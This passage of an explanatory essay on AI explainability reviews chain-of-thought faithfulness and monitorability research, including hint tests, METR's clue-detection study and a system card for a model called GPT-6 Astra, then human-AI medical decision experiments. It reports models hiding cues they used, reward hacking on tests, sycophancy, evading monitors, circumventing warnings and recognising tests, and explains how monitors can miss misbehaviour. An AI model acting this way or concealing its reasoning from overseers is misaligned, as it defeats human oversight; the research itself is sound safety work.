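| The exact wording carries information that readers cannot see | Reword the text and keep its meaning | The answer gets worse |

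*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why written reasoning is more informative when a task requires it. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards. With 60 layers, the model can carry out at most 60 steps in sequence before it has to write a token. That token goes back in at the bottom, and later steps can build on it. A calculation of 200 sequential steps must therefore pass through the written text at least three times.

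On an easier task, the model may write out its reasoning only from habit, which new training could change. Korbak and colleagues expect people to understand most of the written reasoning because models learn to write from human language. They do not claim, even for hard tasks, that the text contains all the relevant reasoning or that its words must have their ordinary meanings.

Some harmful behaviour needs no written reasoning. A model could mark down a job applicant for her ethnicity, or agree with a user to please him, in a single pass through its layers. The chain of thought is therefore a poor guide to whether the bank's model uses postcodes, though it may be good for detecting an agent's plans for complicated sabotage. Korbak and colleagues do not settle whether the most serious harms always require difficult reasoning.

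### The hint test

Most measurements of faithfulness use some version of the following procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the option in the cue.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue in those cases.

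If the cue changes 60 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 15 of them, the model's faithfulness score is 25 per cent.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. Biasing cues of this kind reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks, and the models wrote arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* disputes some of the conclusions people draw from such work, but explains that the written reasoning cannot be the only thing that determines the answer, because the cue changes the answer without ever appearing in the reasoning.

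Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Developers train newer "reasoning models" to do it at length before every answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic still found low rates when they tested two reasoning models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

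These figures depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the exercise and found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier rate. It suggests several possible reasons for the difference, including more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a judge that counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a rate of 60 per cent for a cue that appealed to an expert's opinion and 0 per cent for one that exposed the grading code.

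Chance can also distort the score. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without any cue. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If a cue had pointed to the right answers on the second run, a tester could have wrongly concluded that the model used the cue on these 16 questions without saying so. A hint test's score depends on the cue and the judge as well as the model.

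*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model used, because an account can omit something and still be accurate about the rest. This is a fair objection to calling the whole chain of thought false, but it would not help an auditor if the omitted item were an applicant's postcode. Some accounts also contain false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while using them to answer it.

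Models can also produce unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue. Arcuschin et al. (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. At least one argument must have been wrong, and a bias toward yes may have determined both answers.

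### Can an explanation predict what the model will do?

Other researchers test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives a second model a question, the first model's answer and an altered version of the question, then asks it to predict the first model's new answer. It does this with and without the first model's explanation and measures

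gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 78 per cent with them, the gain is eight percentage points. The paper, which covers 18 leading models according to Davies and Bearman, concludes that explanations do help. Even when there is an average gain, some individual explanations may mislead the predictor.

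*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests explanations by asking models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then running the models on the edited input. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the parts of the input that people considered important. These results are encouraging, but a successful edit shows only that the change was enough to alter the answer. Other changes might have worked too, as with the counterfactual explanations for loan applicants.

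### Monitorability

Safety teams mainly want to know whether a model is misbehaving, so they often don't need a full account of how it reached its answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe. For example, a programming agent might write, "The tests only check the printed total, so I'll print that number", and submit a program that does no calculation. This account of its reasoning is incomplete, because it leaves out how the agent found the tests and why it gave up on a real solution, but any competent monitor would catch the cheating.

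Even a faithful chain of thought can be hard to monitor, because it may be too long or technical for the monitor to follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore proposes separate scores for legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A language model can assign both scores with little compute, but they measure the quality of the text, not how often a monitor catches misbehaviour.

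METR studied how monitorability depends on the difficulty of the task. Its researchers noticed that the clues in Anthropic's earlier tests were so simple that models could use them without writing out any reasoning. They created 131 clues, some of which stated the answer, while others required the model to do a calculation or solve a puzzle to decode them. They attached the clues to mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue rather than a lucky guess.

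They used two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard requires the model to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepts reasoning that shows every major step. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it multiplied 8 by 2 in a dream, then add 7 and answer 23. This fails the strict standard because the model gives a false source for the calculation, but it passes the relaxed one because a reader can see the whole calculation.

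Models often failed the strict standard, even on complicated clues. But among 21,272 runs in which a model needed written reasoning to decode the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

METR then gave another model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the first model had used a clue. This detector caught 99.3 per cent of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of honest solutions. It also caught about 99 per cent of the cases in which the clue was so easy that the first model needed no written reasoning, presumably because a correct answer that does not follow from the written work looks suspicious.

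As with probes, false alarms would be a problem if misbehaviour were rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real one. The experiment was also artificial, because the models normally ignored many of the clues and METR had to instruct them to use them. That instruction may have made the models mention the clues more often. The honest solutions came from different prompts, which could have made them easier to tell apart from the solutions that used clues. METR's results are good evidence against dismissing chains of thought because of low scores on the hint test, but they do not show how well a monitor would work on real misconduct by a newer model.

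### Why this access may not last

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, call chain-of-thought monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. Monitoring is useful because developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer, not for its reasoning. The model therefore has little incentive to make its reasoning look good, so the text may reveal intentions that the answer does not. Developers have found cheating, early signs of undesirable goals and faulty tests this way, and investigators have used reasoning logs after incidents.

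They identify four developments that could make monitoring less effective:

- *More reinforcement learning.* If only the final answer earns a reward, longer training may let the text drift away from readable English.
- *Direct grading of the reasoning.* Developers may reward reasoning for being short, polite or free of alarming statements, and so change what the model writes without changing what it does.
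- *Indirect pressure.* The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people can alter the reasoning too.
- *New architectures.* Some experimental models reason through internal activations and do not need to put their thoughts into words.

Direct grading is the easiest of these for developers to avoid. Suppose a grader penalises the programming agent whenever it writes that it will exploit the tests. The agent can escape the penalty by solving the problem or, usually more easily, by leaving out the sentence. Developers can prevent this by showing the automated grader only the final answer and the actions. Amodei recommends the same precaution for internal readings. Anthropic (2025) stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it publishes with a new model, that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought.

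A strict ban on training the chain of thought would rule out training that can make models' written reasoning more faithful. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to train models to write reasoning from which another model can predict their behaviour. In one example, a model changed its verdict on a moral question to match a user's opinion, without mentioning the opinion in its reasoning. After the training, it wrote out the case for its original verdict and then stated that it was deferring to the user. Korbak and colleagues accept that some supervision of reasoning might make models safer, and advise developers to weigh any gain in safety against any loss of monitorability. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account before releasing a model.

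New architectures are harder to resist because written reasoning can carry relatively little information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas each layer of the model passes thousands of numbers to the next. Removing this limit might give a company a faster or more capable model, so a company that kept it would have to trust its competitors to do the same.

### GPT-6 Astra

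OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The announcement, *Safety overview* (2026), states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability "substantial" and explains how OpenAI measured it.

OpenAI gives Astra a task, then puts a question about Astra's conduct to another model, which acts as the monitor. There are three kinds of question:

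- *Intervention*: did a change that the testers made, such as adding a hint, influence the answer?
- *Process*: which steps did the model take, for example which theorem did it use in a proof?
- *Outcome*: does the result have a certain property, such as code that exploits the scoring system?

OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², which is the share of positive cases it detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that detects 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25 on average. OpenAI runs each test with three monitors that are given different parts of the record.

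| What the monitor sees besides the task | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Less monitorable at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | More monitorable |
| Everything | Less monitorable at most lengths |

Most of the decrease occurred because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none, but some of the decrease remained when OpenAI compared texts of the same length. In one test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while its reasoning gave grounds that seemed independent of that opinion. Turpin and colleagues had found the same failure three years earlier in much weaker models. Astra's final answers in the health test, however, acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. OpenAI does not regard all of the improvement in the second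 row as real, because in two of the tests it came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about the older model.

Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, referred to in the system card, suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, because fewer dangerous tasks now require the model to write down its reasoning.

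OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. It prefers low scores, because a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot disguise it either. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide reasoning that a task required.

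OpenAI does not know why control increased. It is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the reasoning to any significant extent, so avoiding such grading was evidently not enough to prevent the increase, though it may be necessary.

The company released Astra because its tests suggest that the model respects restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor relied on the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour, so less revealing reasoning could have lowered Astra's count even if its behaviour was no better. Tests of what the models did are less vulnerable to this problem. When a warning blocked the way to completing a task, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Astra's good behaviour is harder to interpret,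 however, because its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Press reports claimed that Astra uses a "looped" architecture, which sends activations through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Davies and Bearman say OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. If the 60-layer model described earlier went through its layers four times per token, it could complete the 200-step calculation without writing anything. OpenAI is confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried mainly that other companies would copy the design and take it further. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

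Other recent models besides Astra raise this concern. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and it was no better at controlling that reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier version. However, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model's reasoning reflected its later actions well. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* replies that monitoring misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down, and that many of the evaluators were models from the same family, which may share its blind spots.

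Outsiders can't easily settle such disagreements. Davies and Bearman looked for five kinds of disclosure, including outside access to the raw reasoning, tests of faithfulness and the rate at which monitors miss harmful behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each provide some of these, but none provides all five, and their methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Davies and Bearman hope that publication will make companies reluctant to let monitorability decline, but they acknowledge that OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra and released the model anyway.

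## Whether explanations help people catch a machine's errors

In many workplaces, a person sees a machine's advice and then makes the final decision. Supporters of explanation expect that a doctor or loan officer who sees an explanation of the advice will notice more of the machine's mistakes. Experimenters can test this by giving some people the advice with an explanation and others the advice alone. Their conclusions depend a good deal on what they measure.

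### Reliance and accuracy

Overreliance means accepting a machine's advice when the advice is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Many experiments report only accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, but accuracy can rise while overreliance gets worse.

Suppose a machine is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, its users accept 90 per cent of its right advice and correct 30 per cent of its wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 95 per cent of the right advice and correct 25 per cent of the wrong.

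| Cases out of 100 | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept right advice | 72 | 76 |
| Users reject right advice | 8 | 4 |
| Users correct wrong advice | 6 | 5 |
| Users fail to correct wrong advice | 14 | 15 |
| Right decisions in total | 78 | 81 |

Accuracy rises by three points, but the users catch five of the machine's errors instead of six. In general, if p is the machine's accuracy, a the share of right advice that users accept and c the share of wrong advice that they correct, their accuracy is

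pa + (1 − p)c.

When p is 0.80, a one-point change in a affects the total four times as much as a one-point change in c. When p is 0.95, it affects the total nineteen times as much as a one-point change in c. Users' overall accuracy is therefore a weaker measure of whether they catch the machine's errors when the machine is more accurate.

The explanations prevented four needless rejections but led people to miss one more machine error. They made this system less safe if an uncaught error does more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection. That could be true if the uncaught errors are mostly missed cancers and the needless rejections mostly lead to extra biopsies.

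A user who accepted every piece of advice would score 80, higher than the score of 78 for users without explanations. Researchers therefore also ask whether a person and a machine do better together than the better of the two does alone. They call such an improvement synergy.

Reliance is harder to measure than accuracy, because a doctor who gives the same diagnosis as the machine may have reached it independently. Some experimenters ask for a decision before and after the advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, calculate the influence of the advice as

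(final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision).

If a doctor would give a patient 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, the machine recommends 300, and she settles on 150, the machine's influence is 50/200, or 0.25.

### What the pooled studies found

Most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice itself. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. It expressed each result as a standardised difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People who received advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked without help, but only 0.09 better than people who received advice alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores have a standard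 deviation of ten percentage points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is 0.9 percentage points.

Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers assigned participants to groups properly and whether they excluded many of them from the analysis. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The last figure was not statistically significant. Its interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so the low-risk studies are compatible with a small benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

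The type of explanation made no clear difference. The average gain was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the mental work a task requires. A counterfactual may help someone exploring what could change an outcome but distract someone who has to sort items quickly. This is plausible, but the pooled data do not test it, because many of the studies compared types of explanation without considering how well they suited the task.

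Haag's analysis has a more serious limitation for safety questions, because it measures accuracy but not reliance. A gain of 0.09 could mean that people corrected more errors, or that they accepted more correct advice but corrected fewer errors, as in the table above.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 74 studies to test whether people working with AI systems outperform the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did worse. It tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the machine, and worse when the machine was more accurate. Explanations did not make the combination outperform the better of the two.

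Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies because they suspected that most experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the machine. A typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and participants never found out the right answers. Only ten of the studies included conditions in which participants found them out. When participants received explanations, the human and machine together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone if participants never found out the right answers, and 0.30 better if they did. Without explanations, finding out the right answers made no clear difference.

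This result is promising but tentative. The interval for the positive figure, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned whether participants learned the right answers, so the studies that provided the answers may have differed from the others in other ways. In practice, feedback may also be slow or missing. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct. Berger and colleagues accept that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

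The user studies in DARPA's explainable-AI programme had about 12,700 participants, of whom about 10,800 took part unsupervised. Turek reports that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations could improve performance only when a task was difficult enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable for unusual cases.

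The argument for explanation depends on that last lesson, but Turek gives no effect sizes for it, so it is hard to weigh against published experiments. One of his examples also shows that understanding a machine and catching its errors can be different skills. Radiologists saw a chest X-ray alongside examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They were then better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at telling whether the patient had the condition, and they would have needed to do both to catch an error.

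### Experiments with doctors

To test whether clinicians catch a model's errors, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave them advice from deliberately biased models. The experiment, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

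Each clinician first judged two cases alone, then six with advice from a model, which was biased in three of the six. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The clinicians' accuracy without advice was 73.0 per cent. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

| Source of advice | Advice alone | Advice with heat map |
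|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (the figures in the table are rounded). The difference was not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a benefit at the top of that range would not have made up for the 11.3 points that clinicians lost because of the biased advice.

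The heat maps did contain evidence of the fault, highlighting irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician who saw a highlighted bone still had to realise that the model was probably using it as a sign of age, and that age was a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. In this experiment, the explanations failed at the step where a reader has to recognise the fault.

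Explanations in a doctor's own terms might be easier to use. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier that named the visual signs dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles and outlined where it had found them. First, 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images with the classifier's diagnosis alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with the explanations added. Their average accuracy, with melanomas and moles counting equally, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

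Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so practice could account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues did not tell the participants that the images were the same, and they cite evidence that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. This makes memory a less likely cause, but participants may have become more used to the task. Among the 25 dermatologists tested in person, accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.3 per cent, which was not statistically significant in such a small group.

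The dermatologists also agreed with the classifier slightly more often in the second round. In the 753 cases with eye-tracking data, they disagreed with it 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. They may therefore have improved partly by following the classifier more often, which would raise their accuracy whenever it was right.

Heat maps added less in an experiment with neurosurgeons. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight, about 16 per cent of those assessed, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

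Some experiments cannot show whether people catch errors, because the machine never makes any. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy. But the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who accepted all of it without reading it would have scored 100 per cent.

Nagendran and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked when given AI advice that was sometimes dangerous. In a simulated hospital room, the doctors examined a mannequin and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw the AI's recommendation with four explanations and could revise their doses. If doctors use explanations to identify bad advice, they should presumably look at them more when the advice is bad.

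The doctors' eyes came to rest on the AI screen an average of 962 times in the unsafe scenarios and 704 times in the safe ones. Almost all of this difference came from looking at the recommendation. The average for an explanation was 94 in the unsafe scenarios and 75 in the safe ones. With only 19 doctors, the study was too small to rule out a real difference. Eye movements are also an indirect measure, because a doctor might need only one glance at an explanation to see that it made no sense.

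After the experiment, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but the explanations they rated highly were not the ones they had looked at most. A hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey could therefore buy explanations that its doctors like but rarely use.

### Written reasoning for radiologists

Language models can give doctors reasons in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to understand than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

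- *Standard output*: one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- *Ranked list*: five possible diagnoses, with a short reason for each.
- *Step-by-step reasoning*: an argument that led to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard output. However, they also received slightly better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it gave standard output. One more correct diagnosis in 20 could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

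To remove this advantage, Spitzer and colleagues compared the groups only on cases where the correctness of GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation was the same in every format. Radiologists scored 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6 per cent with standard output, and the reasoning had no statistically significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues note that this comparison excludes the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference. When they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for correctness, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning. The benefit may be real, but it is much less certain than it appears from the headline figure.

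The next table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Standard output | Ranked list (first diagnosis) | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues think that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists judge whether its diagnoses were right. This fits the comparison with the ranked list, whose readers followed wrong advice far more often, but not the comparison with standard output. Radiologists repeated 30.4 per cent of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning, and between 25.0 and 30.6 per cent of those in standard output. There is therefore no sign that reasoning helped them catch more errors than standard output did, although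 GPT-4 made only four errors when it gave reasoning. Radiologists did agree with more of the right diagnoses when they saw reasoning, mainly those for which GPT-4 gave a wrong explanation.

The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, even though accuracy differed between them. In every format, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than the radiologists who used it. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern, called negative synergy, on average when the machine alone performed better than the person alone.

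### Why explanations often fail to reveal errors

People may treat an explanation as a sign of the AI's competence, whatever it contains. In an influential 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive and answered logic questions from the American law-school entrance test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Working together could produce better results than the person or the AI achieved alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so in the formula above, a went up and c went down.

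Also in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a different problem, which arises even when the explanation is the model itself. In several experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple additive formula that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some participants could see the formula's weights, while others saw only its inputs and its estimate.

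People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula predicted its output better. But seeing the weights made people worse at correcting large mistakes, such as those about an apartment with an unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Someone following the arithmetic may not consider whether the apartment is unusual. This agrees with the DARPA finding about the effort of interpreting explanations.

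The format of an explanation can also narrow people's thinking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest this as one reason the ranked list produced poor results. They cite Baruch Fischhoff's research on fault trees, diagrams that list the possible causes of a failure. People who see a list of causes tend to underestimate what it leaves out, and a longer list looks more complete. For example, a radiologist given five possible diagnoses may not consider others.

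Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that overreliance is often a reasonable choice. Checking an answer takes effort, and people compare that effort with what they expect to gain. Suppose an AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and each error a worker misses costs her 10 pence. Checking an answer saves her 2 pence on average. If a full check takes a minute and she values a minute's effort at 5 pence, she will accept the answer unchecked. If an explanation cuts the check to ten seconds, she values the effort at less than 1 penny, so checking becomes worthwhile.

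Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Some explanations showed the AI's route on the maze, so participants could see whether it went through a wall. When the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check, explanations made participants rely on the AI less when it was wrong. Explanations that were harder to check did not have this effect. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced this overreliance. These results are evidence that people can use explanations critically.

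By the same calculation, workers have less reason to check very accurate systems. If the AI in the worker's example is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, a check saves her 0.2 pence on average, which is not worth even ten seconds' effort. An employer could change this by making missed errors cost her more, but the pay and workload of hospital staff may give them far less reason to catch a rare error than the hospital has.

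Raymond Fok and Dan Weld argue more broadly from such research that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer, and that few do. For example, a route through a maze can prove that an exit is correct, but someone given a list of the words that made a review seem positive still has to read the review to know whether the reviewer liked the book. Weld's scepticism about this use of explanations came after he had called understanding machines the key problem of AI safety in 2017.

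Their account fits the clinical results well. A heat map over a lung image shows a doctor which areas a model's output was based on, but she still has to interpret the image herself. The dermatologists' explanations should have been easier to verify, because a doctor can check whether the named sign is inside the outline.

Taken literally, the claim is slightly too strong, because an explanation can expose a bad reason without showing the right answer. In Jabbour's experiment, a heat map that highlighted bones gave clinicians a good reason to ignore the advice. But they would then have had to diagnose the patient alone, with 73 per cent accuracy, and the advice could still have been right, since some patients over 80 do have pneumonia. For someone deciding about one patient, knowing that the model's answer rests on a bad reason is less useful than knowing whether the answer is wrong.

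### When the explanation itself is wrong

An incorrect explanation can cause mistakes even when the advice is right. In the standard-output and ranked-list groups of the radiology experiment, radiologists' agreement with a correct diagnosis was 9 to 13 points lower when GPT-4's explanation was wrong. Some radiologists may have noticed the faulty reasoning and rejected a correct answer because of it. But the right and wrong explanations came from different cases, and some of the cases with wrong explanations may also have been harder.

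Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were no less likely to agree with the machine's diagnosis when the explanation was wrong. This helped their scores because they still gave the right diagnosis, but it could do harm later if they learned something false from the explanation and applied it to another patient.

Philipp Spitzer and other colleagues found an effect of this kind in an earlier experiment with 160 participants. When an AI gave correct advice with incorrect explanations, people picked up faulty ways of reasoning about the task. They did worse while working with the AI, and their understanding was still impaired when they later worked without it. A test that scores only the decisions people make with the AI would miss the later effect.

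### Ways to make people check

One remedy is to make people think before they can accept the advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 participants, who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

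Asking users to decide first may also lead them to reject more good advice. Suppose the users in the opening example decide first, then accept 85 per cent of the right advice and correct 45 per cent of the wrong advice. They catch nine errors instead of six, but they also reject 12 right answers instead of eight, so their score falls from 78 to 77. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a first impression, but helped very little afterwards. A hospital may therefore have to choose between catching more of the machine's errors and using more of its correct advice.

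Showing fewer explanations may also help. In an earlier study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists saw every explanation the classifier produced, including low-confidence ones, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. In the 2025 study, dermatologists saw only the most confident explanation. Chanda and colleagues think this made the explanations less confusing and more often correct, but the classifier in that study was also more accurate and the dermatologists had fewer other tasks.

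The re-analysis by Berger and colleagues is a reason to train people with feedback. Before doctors use a machine on patients, a hospital could have them practise with it on old cases with known outcomes, including some that the machine got wrong. Experiments would need to vary the feedback at random to test whether it works, and then check whether the skill lasts after the feedback stops.

People whose job is to examine the machine may benefit more from explanations than people who have to use its advice. Researchers in the DARPA programme devised a structured procedure, modelled on the reviews soldiers hold after an exercise, for assessing an AI's decisions. People who followed it found more of the flaws in the AI's reasoning and raised fewer false alarms than people who had the explanations alone. Turek describes a tool that let people test image classifiers for hidden backdoors. It generated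 altered images that suggested what the trigger might look like, and the user then tried the suspected trigger on the classifier. As of September 2020, people with this tool did better than the automated detectors.

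## What explanations have done in deployed systems

Laboratory experiments can show that an explanation reveals a planted fault, or that it changes how doctors judge a test case. They cannot show whether fewer patients come to harm in a hospital that uses explanations. Four kinds of evidence from real use bear on that question, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. *Controlled field trial.* People do their ordinary work with or without explanations, and researchers compare the results. If chance decides who gets the explanations, other causes are unlikely to account for the difference.
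2. *Before-and-after comparison.* An organisation introduces explanations and measures what changes. Anything else that changed in the same period could be the cause.
3. *Documented case.* Investigators reconstruct what happened in one system. This can establish that something is possible, but not how often it happens.
4. *Developer's own report.* A company describes results with its own product. Such reports can be very detailed, but the company decides what to measure and publish.

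No published trial appears to have measured harm to patients or customers with and without explanations, so whether explanations reduce harm remains unsettled. The best field studies measure sales and factory output instead.

### Who uses explanations

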